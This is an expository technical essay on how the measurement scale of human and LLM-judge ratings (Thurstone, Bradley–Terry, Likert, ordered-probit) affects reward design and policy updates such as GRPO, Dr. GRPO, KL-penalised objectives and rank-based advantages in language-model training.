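In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference $u_A - u_B$ is the logarithm of the odds that A beats B. If A wins 76 per cent of the time, the odds are 3.17 to 1 and the difference is 1.15. If B beats C at the same rate, the odds multiply to about 10 to 1, so A should beat C 91 per cent of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 92 per cent, and it would take a lot of data to tell the two models apart. Developers often use the Bradley–Terry formula to train reward models, which are networks that learn to score answers from people's preferences.

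Differences on the Bradley–Terry scale can be compared, but they measure how predictable a preference is, not how much is at stake. If judges prefer a medical answer to a copy with a spelling mistake 99 times out of 100, the difference is 4.6. If one answer recommends a safe dose of a drug and another a dangerous one, but few judges know the right dose and the safe answer wins only 60 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.41. The spelling mistake therefore counts for about eleven times as much as the dangerous dose. Even if the model fits both rates perfectly, using these numbers as rewards would give spelling far too much weight in training.

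### Eleven piles of statements

Comparing every pair is slow, because 130 statements make 8,385 pairs. For attitude questionnaires, Thurstone used a quicker method called equal-appearing intervals. In a study he published with Ernest Chave in 1929, 300 people sorted 130 statements about the church into eleven piles that seemed evenly spaced, from the most favourable to the most hostile. Each statement's scale value was the median of the positions people gave it. Other people could then mark the statements they agreed with, and their score was an average of those statements' scale values.

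The equal spacing here comes from telling sorters to space the piles evenly. The method assumes that they can and do follow this instruction, and that their own opinions don't affect where they put a statement. In 1952 Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif found that opinions can affect the sorting. When people sorted statements about Black Americans, those with strong views in favour of equality put many statements that others considered neutral into the hostile piles. The distances between statements therefore depended on who sorted them.

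A developer who prompts a judge to keep all steps from 1 to 10 equally large relies on the same assumptions. The instruction may well help, but it does not measure the steps.

### Likert's shortcut

Likert wanted to do without the sorters. His respondents chose one of five options for each statement, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove". He scored the options 1 to 5, reversed the scoring for statements that expressed the opposite attitude, and added up each respondent's scores.

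Likert first tried a more laborious scoring method, which used the share of respondents who chose each option to place it on a normal curve. Its totals correlated at about 0.99 with those from his simpler method, so he kept the simpler one. He also tested that method on a Thurstone-style questionnaire about war. *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* (1941) recounts that the same people answered the questionnaire in both Thurstone's format and Likert's. Likert, Roslow and Murphy reported in *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales* (1934) that the simpler scoring was more reliable than Thurstone's and still correlated highly with it.

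This is good evidence that Likert's totals put people in much the same order, but poor evidence about spacing, because almost any two scorings in the same order correlate highly. Suppose people use the numbers 1 to 5 equally often, and we replace them with their squares: 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The top step is now three times as large as the bottom one, but the old and new numbers still have a correlation of 0.98. Two totals can therefore have a correlation of 0.99 even if the steps are quite uneven.

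Strictly speaking, a Likert *scale* is the sum of the responses to many statements, and the response to one statement is a Likert *item*. People now use "Likert scale" for both, which has confused the debate. A judge's single grade from 1 to 10 resembles an item, while the reward that Ben Shoham and colleagues calculated from four separate grades is closer to a short scale.

### What averages can get wrong

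In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert. Every article that analyzed ordinal data treated the ratings as metric (as ordinary measured quantities). Liddell and Kruschke then showed that this can lead researchers to find a difference that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or get the direction of a difference wrong.

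Their alternative is the ordered-probit model, which adapts Thurstone's idea to ratings. Each rater has a perceived quality in mind, which varies from rater to rater along a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Thresholds $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ cut this line into segments, one for each rating, and the probability of rating $k$ is the area between two neighbouring thresholds:

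$$P(k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1} - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The lowest and highest segments have no outer limit. The table applies this formula to four imaginary films rated from 1 to 5 stars, with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

| Film | Mean perceived quality | Spread | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|
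| A | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| B | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.72 |
| C | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.93 |
| D | 6.6 | 3.0 | 4.48 |

Films A and B have equal latent means, but their average ratings differ by three quarters of a star. Film D has a much higher latent mean than film A but the same average rating. Film C has a higher latent mean than film A but a lower average rating. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Kruschke's blog post about the article, graphs the same three errors.

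The thresholds in this example are evenly spaced, and the problem arises because the scale ends at 5. Viewers who love film C can't give it more than five stars, while those who hate it can give it as little as one. Unequal steps are a separate, common problem. *PyMC3 implementation of the ordinal probit model*, which refits Liddell and Kruschke's data on 36 real films, fixes the outer thresholds at 1.5 and 4.5 and estimates the inner ones at 2.25 and 3.09. A four-star rating then covers almost twice as wide a range as a two-star rating.

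Reversals also occur with real ratings. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides on the psychologist Matti Vuorre's website, compares ratings of films 5 and 10 in a dataset. A t test puts film 10 ahead by 0.14 standard deviations, and an ordered-probit model puts it behind by 0.20. Both results are statistically significant. The example is cherry-picked, according to the slides.

It is less clear which analysis is right. *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), another post by Kruschke, shows a similar reversal between films 5 and 6. Film 5 in the 36-film data is the thriller Miss Sloane, which got 793 five-star and 180 one-star ratings out of 1,201. With the outer thresholds at 1.5 and 4.5, a normal curve that matches these two shares has its centre near 6.5, beyond the top threshold. This estimate assumes that the one-star raters are the lower tail of the same curve as the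 fans. They may instead be a separate camp, the kind of split group that Thurstone warned about. Kruschke cautions in the comments that reviewers choose which films to rate and that the mean is not the only guide to a film's quality. In the simulations the true order is known, so they prove that averages can reverse it, but the film ratings show only that the two methods disagree.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, have a way of telling when a comparison of averages is safe without assuming a normal curve. In their invented data, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad:

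| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

When the answers are scored 1 to 5, the students are sadder on average, with 3.62 against 2.75 for the Marines. But if the four levels from "never" to "often" are worth 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and "always" is still worth 5, the Marines are sadder, with 2.26 against 1.98. No scoring that keeps the levels in order could reverse the result if, at every level, at least as many students as Marines had reached that level or a higher one. A developer can check this condition, called stochastic dominance, by counting grades. When it fails, somebody has to decide how many cases of "often" outweigh one of "always". *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, points out that tests based on ranks also make this trade-off, but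 the user doesn't see it.

A more ordinary problem with averaging is that it wastes data. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordered-probit models to people's ratings of machine-written text, such as summaries and restaurant descriptions. They used the fitted models to simulate experiments in which one system really was better than another, and counted how often ordinal and linear analyses detected the difference. The ordinal analysis always did better, and with 50 texts it detected differences about as often as the linear analysis did with 100. Its advantage was largest when raters varied a lot and the true difference was small. The simulated data came from an ordinal model, which favored the ordinal analysis, so real ratings may show a smaller gap.

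### The case for averaging anyway

In medical education, Jamieson reopened the debate over Stevens's rules in 2004 with an article criticizing the use of averages for Likert data. She also argued that even if the response options are equally spaced, the data can be skewed, for example when most students "agree" or "strongly agree" that a course was useful.

Geoffrey Norman's reply, *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics* (2010), cites studies going back to the 1930s which found that the usual tests are robust, meaning that a t test keeps roughly its nominal error rate even when the data are skewed whole numbers from 1 to 5. Norman is right about that, but the test concerns only the numbers, as in Lord's story about the football shirts. The imaginary films A and B do have different average ratings. The false alarm is the further conclusion that the typical viewer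 thinks more highly of film A.

In 2007 and 2008, James Carifio and Rocco Perla defended averaging on different grounds, arguing that critics confuse the five boxes of a single item with the whole scale. A single item may be ordinal, they said, but the sum of many items behaves much like an interval scale. Liddell and Kruschke report that averaging several ordinal measurements does not solve or even reduce the problem. Both can be right, depending on the items. If the thresholds differ from item to item, the uneven steps partly cancel and the total rises fairly smoothly with the underlying attitude, at least in the middle of the range. If all the items have the same uneven thresholds, the total is uneven in the same way, and in either case it still has a ceiling.

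It is hard to tell how often any of this changes a conclusion. In *Development of the SWB-HL*, a study of a well-being questionnaire for older adults with hearing loss, the averages of 18 items correlated at 0.92 with the means from an ordered-probit model, but the example with the squares shows that a high correlation proves little. *Under my umbrella* (2025) describes a data set with average ratings near the middle of the scale, where linear and ordinal analyses found about the same variation in effects between studies. The risk of a wrong conclusion seems greatest near the ends of a scale and when spreads differ. Raw ratings can hide the spread. In simulations in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, items with a true standard deviation of 8 had ratings with a standard deviation of only 1.5 to 2. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) argue that finding out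 whether averaging is harmless often requires fitting an ordinal model, and that anyone who has done so may as well use its results.

In 2010 Fritz Drasgow, Oleksandr Chernyshenko and Stephen Stark argued that Thurstone had been right to assume that people agree with statements close to their own position. Likert's method assumes instead that the more of a trait people have, the more strongly they agree. A hermit might disagree with "I enjoy a quiet chat with one friend", and so might someone who would rather be at a party. Adding up 1-to-5 scores then gives these two people the same number for opposite reasons.

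If that is correct, even the order of the scores can be wrong. Drasgow and colleagues wrote about people describing themselves, so their evidence doesn't apply directly to a judge grading someone else's work. But some rubric criteria can also be missed in either direction. An answer can fail "gives the right amount of detail" by being too short or too long, and the grade doesn't show which.

### From human raters to model judges

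The arithmetic of the film example applies to any rater with a limited scale, including a language model. It matters more as training succeeds, because once most of a policy's answers get a 9 or a 10, improvements beyond the top threshold no longer raise the grade, while mistakes still lower it. Averaging several grades for each answer, from one judge or a panel, then disadvantages answers that divide opinion, as with film C.

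The estimates from human data do not transfer to LLM judges. Film reviewers' thresholds don't show where a model puts the boundary between a 7 and an 8, and Howcroft and Rieser's finding that half as many texts are enough depends on how much human raters vary. Judgments from a panel of models may also be less independent than those from a group of people, since models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes. Ten verdicts from such a panel may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones.

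Thurstone's method has a more basic problem, because it works only when a judge's verdicts vary. Developers control much of that variation in a language model through its temperature, a setting for how randomly it picks each word. At temperature zero a judge will normally give the same verdict every time, so every preference rate is 0 or 100 per cent and the formula returns infinite distances. At higher temperatures the rates become informative, but they depend on the setting. A judge that answers with a single word, A or B, and prefers A 76 per cent of the time at temperature 1 will prefer it about 91 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5.

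Halving the temperature doubles every Bradley–Terry difference, but this only changes the unit, which an interval scale permits. A developer still needs to test whether the judge's differences add up, so that the difference between A and C equals the difference between A and B plus that between B and C. The developer could take three answers and measure how often A beats B and B beats C, showing each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first. If both rates are 76 per cent, A should beat C in roughly 91 per cent of comparisons. If A instead beat C in only 80 per cent of several hundred comparisons, no set of Bradley–Terry scores would fit this judge's preferences among the three answers.

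## Which changes of scale alter a policy update

A judge whose preferences fit no interval scale is a problem only if the algorithm uses the distances between grades. We can test this by replacing the grades with other numbers in the same order and checking whether the result changes. If it never changes, an ordinal scale is enough. If it stays the same only under affine changes to the grades, the algorithm needs an interval scale.

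Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this test into a general method in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Many reward functions usually fit the same data. For example, a ranking of four answers fits the grades 1, 2, 4 and 9 and the grades 2, 7, 8 and 9 equally well. The data are good enough for a given purpose if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. Whether a ranking is good enough therefore depends on what the developer uses it for.

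### The best answer and the average answer

A ranking of the answers is enough to find the best policy for a single prompt, because that policy always writes the answer with the highest grade. Shuffling the grades of the other answers would not change the best policy.

But a policy in training also writes worse answers, and the algorithm has to compare imperfect policies. Relabelling the grades without changing their order can change which policy has the higher expected grade, as in the earlier example of a steady policy and a risky one.

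Affine changes can't cause such a reversal. If every grade $r$ becomes $ar + b$, with $a$ positive, then

$$\mathbb{E}[ar + b] = a\,\mathbb{E}[r] + b$$

and the policy with the higher average before the change still has the higher average afterwards.

Any other relabelling reverses at least one comparison. Take three answers with grades $l < m < h$. Writing the middle answer every time is exactly as good as writing the best one with probability

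$$q = \frac{m - l}{h - l}$$

and the worst one otherwise. With the original grades 2, 7 and 9, $q$ is 5/7, or 71 per cent. With the new grades 1, 2 and 9, it is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. A policy that writes the best answer half the time and the worst answer otherwise therefore loses to the middle answer under the first set of grades and beats it under the second. Only affine changes keep $q$ the same for every three answers. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for tasks with many steps, building on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries.

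With many prompts, the algorithm also averages over prompts. Adding five points to the grade of every answer to one prompt makes no difference, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets. Doubling the grades for one prompt makes that prompt count twice as much. Maximizing expected reward therefore requires the same unit for all prompts, but each prompt can have its own zero point.

Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms often don't find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies, even if only the final policy matters and the best policy depends on order alone. They also prove that noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfect ones, because the error rates reveal how far apart the compared options are. This result requires unlimited data and noise of exactly the assumed form.

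### What the KL penalty adds

A KL penalty makes even the best policy depend on the distances between grades. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels and the objective becomes

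$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The odds between two answers are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Adding a constant to all rewards still changes nothing, but multiplying them all by ten now has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. The unit therefore matters only relative to $\beta$, and a developer who multiplies the rewards by some factor can undo the effect by multiplying $\beta$ by the same factor.

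No choice of $\beta$ can correct uneven spacing, because $\beta$ scales all gaps by the same factor. The table shows the best policy for the four answers from the first GRPO example under both sets of grades. It assumes that the reference model gives each answer a probability of 25 per cent, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the developer rescales grades to the range from 0 to 1 as before.

| Original grade | Share under $\pi^*$ | New grade | Share under $\pi^*$ |
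|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 2 | 0.04% |
| 8 | 22.9% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 69.5% | 9 | 99.6% |

The second-best answer falls from 22.9 per cent to 0.4 per cent, although the judge's ranking is the same.

Since the spacing matters, some researchers choose it deliberately. Every increasing transformation of a reward preserves the ranking of answers. For rewards from a Bradley–Terry model, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends subtracting a reference value and then taking the logarithm of the logistic function of the result. This compresses differences between good answers. Raising the original reward from the reference value to 2 points above it adds 0.57 to the transformed reward, but raising it another 2 points adds only 0.11. The transformed rewards are logarithms of probabilities, so adding the rewards for helpfulness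 and harmlessness corresponds to requiring an answer to be good in both respects. The paper reports substantial improvements over untransformed rewards.

*InfAlign* (2024) removes the original spacing between rewards. It replaces each answer's reward with the share of the reference policy's answers that it beats, so an answer that beats 80 per cent of them gets 0.8. This spreads the new rewards of the reference policy's answers evenly between 0 and 1, and any strictly increasing relabelling of the original rewards gives the same result. $\pi^*$ still depends on the distances between the new rewards, but a distance is now the share of the reference policy's answers that lie between two answers.

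### The running example with new grades

GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every grade $r_i$ in a group becomes $ar_i + b$, the mean $m$ becomes $am + b$ and the standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$. The advantage is then

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a m + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

which is the old advantage. The constants $a$ and $b$ can even differ from group to group.

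With GRPO, each prompt can therefore have its own unit as well as its own zero point, which is a weaker requirement than expected reward imposes. But GRPO also removes differences in spread between prompts. A group with rewards 0.70, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.77 gets the same advantages as one with 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, although its rewards are only a tenth as far apart.

Affine changes are also the only ones that standard GRPO ignores in general. Here are the four answers again, with rank advantages added for comparison:

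| Original grade | GRPO advantage | New grade | GRPO advantage | Rank advantage (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.67 | 1 | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 2 | −0.65 | −0.33 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 9 | 1.62 | 1.00 |

The new grades have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.08. The second answer, which the original grades slightly reinforced, now has a clearly negative advantage. The third answer's advantage is zero, and the best answer's is almost three quarters larger than before. In the toy model with four equally likely answers, one small step now lowers the second answer's probability from 25 to 23.3 per cent, whereas the original grades raised it to 25.3 per cent. If the judge's grades are only ordinal, both updates are equally faithful to its ranking.

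The order of the grades limits the advantages somewhat. With four different grades, the best answer's advantage lies between 0.58 and 1.73, and the worst answer's between −1.73 and −0.58. The second-worst answer's advantage can range from −1 to 0.58, and the second-best answer's from −0.58 to 1. For these two middle answers, even whether the update encourages or discourages them depends on the spacing of the grades.

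The spacing of grades affects a GRPO update only when a group contains at least three different grades. With two answers, the better one always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* GRPO therefore uses only the order of the two grades, and a difference of one point has the same effect as a difference of nine. Spacing also has no effect in larger groups if the judge uses only two grades, such as pass and fail, because an affine change can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order.

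### The quarrel over the standard deviation

Critics of dividing by the standard deviation mostly have mathematics problems in mind, where rewards are 0 or 1. The division gives extra weight to prompts where the rewards barely differ, which are the questions the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They used Dr. GRPO, their variant without the division, to train a seven-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Dr. GRPO also removes a bias related to answer length, so we can't tell from this score what effect removing the division had.

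Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the extra weight exactly. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and GRPO's update for the prompt equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct answers and that of the incorrect ones. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. For eight answers, a prompt with one correct answer gets a factor of 0.33 under GRPO and an evenly split one gets 0.50. Under Dr. GRPO, the factors are 0.11 and 0.25. The lopsided prompt therefore counts 66 per cent as much as the evenly split one with the division and 44 per cent as much without it. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick find that the division raises the share of the training signal from extremely easy or hard prompts from 13.9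 to 24.7 per cent.

Subtracting the mean reward is harmless because it only multiplies the expected update by a constant. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages equal those of an older method up to a constant factor. The older method subtracts the average reward of the *other* answers from each answer's reward, which leaves the expected update unchanged.

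Dropping the division has also helped outside mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to express how sure they are, and its scores rose by 0.06 on average without the division, though that comparison used a single model. Some bias remains either way. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), training underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard prompts and overestimates it for sufficiently easy ones, because groups in which every answer gets the same reward drop out.

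Choosing between Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO is harder for a judge's grades than for right-or-wrong rewards. A correct answer is worth 1 on every mathematics problem, so the unit is the same everywhere. A judge may use the whole range from 1 to 10 for poems but only 6 to 8 for legal questions. Dr. GRPO would then give the poems more weight, even if the legal answers differed just as much in quality. Standard GRPO would correct this but also magnify trivial differences between nearly equal answers. A narrow spread of grades can mean that the answers are similar or that the judge uses little of the scale, and neither method can distinguish the two cases.

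The division also weakens the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that for large groups, dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ amounts to replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$. As the policy settles on one answer, $\sigma$ shrinks and so does the penalty. They also find that when there are only two possible answers, the better answer's probability once training converges depends on $\beta$ and the reference model, but not on how much better the answer is. With the common setting of $\beta = 0.04$ and large groups, that probability is at least 99.8 per cent, provided that the reference model gives the answer a nonzero probability.

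Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50 per cent, and one answer's reward is only 0.01 higher. With $\beta = 0.04$, the formula for $\pi^*$ raises the better answer's probability to 56 per cent, whereas standard GRPO would raise it almost to 100 per cent. The analysis ignores clipping, which limits each step but doesn't change where the policy settles if the steps are small. Vojnovic and Yun recover the behaviour of $\pi^*$ by dropping the division and changing how GRPO estimates the divergence.

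### Ranks have a spacing too

Rank advantages avoid the whole problem of relabelling. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, defines an answer's advantage as its average result against the other answers in the group, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that with error-free comparisons this equals

$$A_i = \frac{2\rho_i - (n-1)}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $\rho_i$ is the number of answers that answer $i$ beats, with ties counting as half. Among four answers, the second-worst beats one, so its advantage is (2 − 3)/3 = −0.33. Replacing the grades with any strictly increasing function of them changes no win into a loss, so it changes no advantage. Yu contrasts this with standard GRPO, which tolerates only affine changes within each group.

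This protection applies only to the quantity the judge compares. If the reward is a sum of several grades, relabelling one of them can change the order of the sums. For example, an answer with 2 points for correctness and none for clarity ties with one that gets 1 point for each. If full correctness is worth 3 points instead of 2, the first answer scores 3 against 2, and its rank advantage rises.

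Ranks also have to be converted to numbers before an algorithm can use them, so a developer who switches to ranks replaces the judge's spacing with one the developer chooses. Yu's four advantages are two thirds of a point apart, and *GOPO* spaces the answers in a group equally between −2 and 2. Up to a constant factor, either method gives four answers the same advantages as Dr. GRPO would if the judge had graded them 1, 2, 3 and 4. A developer could instead use the advantages −1, −1, −1 and 3, which also depend only on order but reward only the winner.

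Yu's choice at least has a reason behind it. Averaged over many groups, an answer's advantage is the probability that it beats a random answer from the current policy minus the probability that it loses. The distance between two answers therefore depends on how much of the policy's output lies between them. Suppose a policy writes poor, fair and good answers with probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 per cent. Their expected advantages are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, so the steps are equal. If the probabilities are instead 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the advantages are −0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The step from fair to good shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2, although the answers are the same. *InfAlign* measures distances in a similar way, but against a fixed reference policy, so its distances don't change during training.

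Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, want rewards to preserve the order of the answers and to differ in proportion to the answers' differences in quality, which they call margin awareness. They reward each answer by the number of other answers in its group that it beats, and argue that this provides both properties. These rewards do preserve order, but four consistently ranked answers get 0, 1, 2 and 3 wins whether the worst is slightly weaker than the rest or dangerously wrong. Differences in wins would be proportional to differences in quality only if the policy's answers happened to be evenly spread over the range of quality.

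### An update without an objective

With three or more grades, GRPO has another peculiarity: there may be no single quantity that it maximizes. For right-or-wrong rewards there is one. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that for large groups GRPO maximizes the average over prompts of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so climbing the function amounts to climbing $p$ and dividing by the standard deviation. The function rises whenever $p$ does, so it has the same best policy as $p$ itself. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it to plain $p$.

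*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) proves that this doesn't extend to judges with more than two grades. If a training algorithm maximizes some quantity, each update is like a step uphill on a landscape where each point is a policy and its height is that quantity. The height gained between two points must be the same by every route. The curl condition is the mathematical form of this requirement.

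Their counterexample uses the grades 1, 2 and 3 and groups of two, so that the better answer gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities with which the policy writes answers of each grade. An answer graded 1 loses to every better answer, and so on, which makes the expected advantages

$$F_1 = -(p_2 + p_3), \qquad F_2 = p_1 - p_3, \qquad F_3 = p_1 + p_2$$

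Since the probabilities sum to 1, we can use $p_1$ and $p_2$ as coordinates. The slope in the direction of $p_1$ is the gain from moving probability from grade 3 to grade 1, which is $F_1 - F_3 = -1 - p_2$. The slope in the direction of $p_2$ is $F_2 - F_3 = p_1 - 1$. If these were the slopes of a smooth function, the first would change with $p_2$ at the same rate as the second changes with $p_1$. The rates are −1 and 1, and their difference, −2, is the curl. Because the curl is not zero, no smooth function has these slopes.

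On the map, moving from a policy that writes only responses graded 1 to one that writes only responses graded 2 gains a height of 1. Moving from only 2s to only 3s gains another 1, for a total of 2. But moving directly from only 1s to only 3s also gains just 1, because a win counts the same whatever the margin. The policy that writes only 3s would therefore have to be both 1 and 2 higher than the policy that writes only 1s.

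Larger groups don't help. In very large ones, each of the three moves gains $\pi$ (the number 3.14), the full rise of Davis and Recht's function as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. This is because dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit of the grades, which is also why each prompt can have its own scale. A policy that mixes 1s and 3s has twice the spread of one that mixes 1s and 2s in the same proportions, but the division removes that difference.

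Patel and colleagues argue that updates with a proper objective converge reliably instead of cycling, but their proof doesn't show that GRPO cycles in practice. For one prompt and a large group, GRPO's expected update is the gradient of the expected reward divided by a positive number, so a small enough step still raises the expected reward. Cycling could arise when many prompts share the same parameters and the prompts' relative weights keep changing. Ranking the answers instead doesn't prevent this, since GRPO already uses only their order in groups of two. The target of Yu's update also moves with the policy, because each step raises the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. But Yu proves that, in the simple case where a given answer always gets the same reward, only policies restricted to the best answers are stable.

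Patel and colleagues restore an objective by splitting each grade into yes-or-no questions: did the answer get at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on? Their method standardizes the replies to each question separately and adds up the results. For large groups it maximizes, for each prompt,

$$\frac{2}{\pi} \sum_{m=2}^{K} \Delta_m \arcsin\sqrt{P_m}$$

where $K$ is the number of grades, $P_m$ is the probability of getting at least the $m$-th grade, and $\Delta_m$ is the distance between that grade and the one below it. With whole-number grades every $\Delta_m$ is 1, and if the possible grades were 1, 2, 4 and 9, the distances would be 1, 2 and 5. So the objective exists, but it depends on the spacing. Some of the versions they trained also lose the guarantee, because weights based on the group's median, or normalization across a whole batch, tie the questions together again.

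### The scale each objective needs

The table assumes error-free grades and ignores clipping.

| What the algorithm does | Changes of grades that it ignores | Scale it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the single best answer to each prompt | Any order-preserving relabelling, separately for each prompt | Ordinal |
| Maximizes expected reward, as Dr. GRPO does | One positive factor for all prompts, and a separate added constant for each prompt | Interval, with the same unit for all prompts |
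| Maximizes expected reward with a KL penalty | A separate added constant for each prompt; a new unit only if $\beta$ changes with it | Interval, with the unit fixed relative to $\beta$ |
| Standard GRPO, three or more different grades in a group | A separate affine change for each group | Interval within each prompt |
| Standard GRPO, groups of two or only two grades | Any order-preserving relabelling | Ordinal |
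| Patel and colleagues' yes-or-no split, without added weights | One positive factor for all prompts, and a separate added constant for each prompt | Interval, with the same unit for all prompts |
| Rank advantages | Any order-preserving relabelling, separately for each group | Ordinal, with a spacing that the developer chooses |

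## What rankings leave out

Rank advantages don't change when grades are relabelled in the same order, because they ignore the distances between grades. This loses no information if the distances are meaningless. But some answers are much better than others, and a policy that cannot improve everywhere at once should prioritize the improvements that matter most.

### One medical error against two points of style

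*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on the first prompt, and model B has better spelling and style on the other two, so model B wins two comparisons out of three. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic gain is worth 0.2, model A is better by 99.6 overall. If the correction were worth only 0.1, the three comparisons would come out the same, but model B would be better by 0.3.

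No algorithm that uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always select the most preferred feasible policy. To prove this, suppose training can produce only two policies, which differ on two prompts, each giving the better answer to a different one. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They want different policies, yet they would label every pair of answers the same way. An algorithm given only those labels has to return the same policy to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong policy. More comparisons don't help, because the developers would agree on those too. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the thing we want to know can change without any change in the data.

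The theorem doesn't cover all ordinal data. Comparing the sizes of two improvements also gives ordinal data, and the two developers would disagree about whether the medical correction is a bigger improvement than the spelling correction.

The result also depends on which policies are feasible. If training could produce a policy that gives the best answer to every prompt, the order of the answers would be enough to identify that policy. To see whether real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The loss ended higher than it started for 27 per cent of the examples, though some of these increases may be due to overfitting or noise rather than a forced trade-off.

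Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how bad the resulting policy can be. They picture a language model as a fixed set of strategies with too little capacity to choose the right one for every prompt. Here is an example of theirs with numbers filled in, for a policy that has to use one strategy throughout:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
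|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The cautious strategy has the highest total value but is never the best on any prompt, so counting wins selects the direct strategy instead. If the cautious answers were worth only 0.1 each, the rankings would be the same and the direct strategy would be the right choice. Zhao and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, there is some objective on which the best feasible policy is better by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how much a typical training run loses.

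They suspect that this affects reasoning models, because backtracking to check earlier work is a cautious strategy that is often unnecessary on any single question. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, and it mostly preferred the answer without backtracking. But the same judge might also have given backtracking lower grades, so the result may come from the judge's bias against backtracking rather than from the comparison format.

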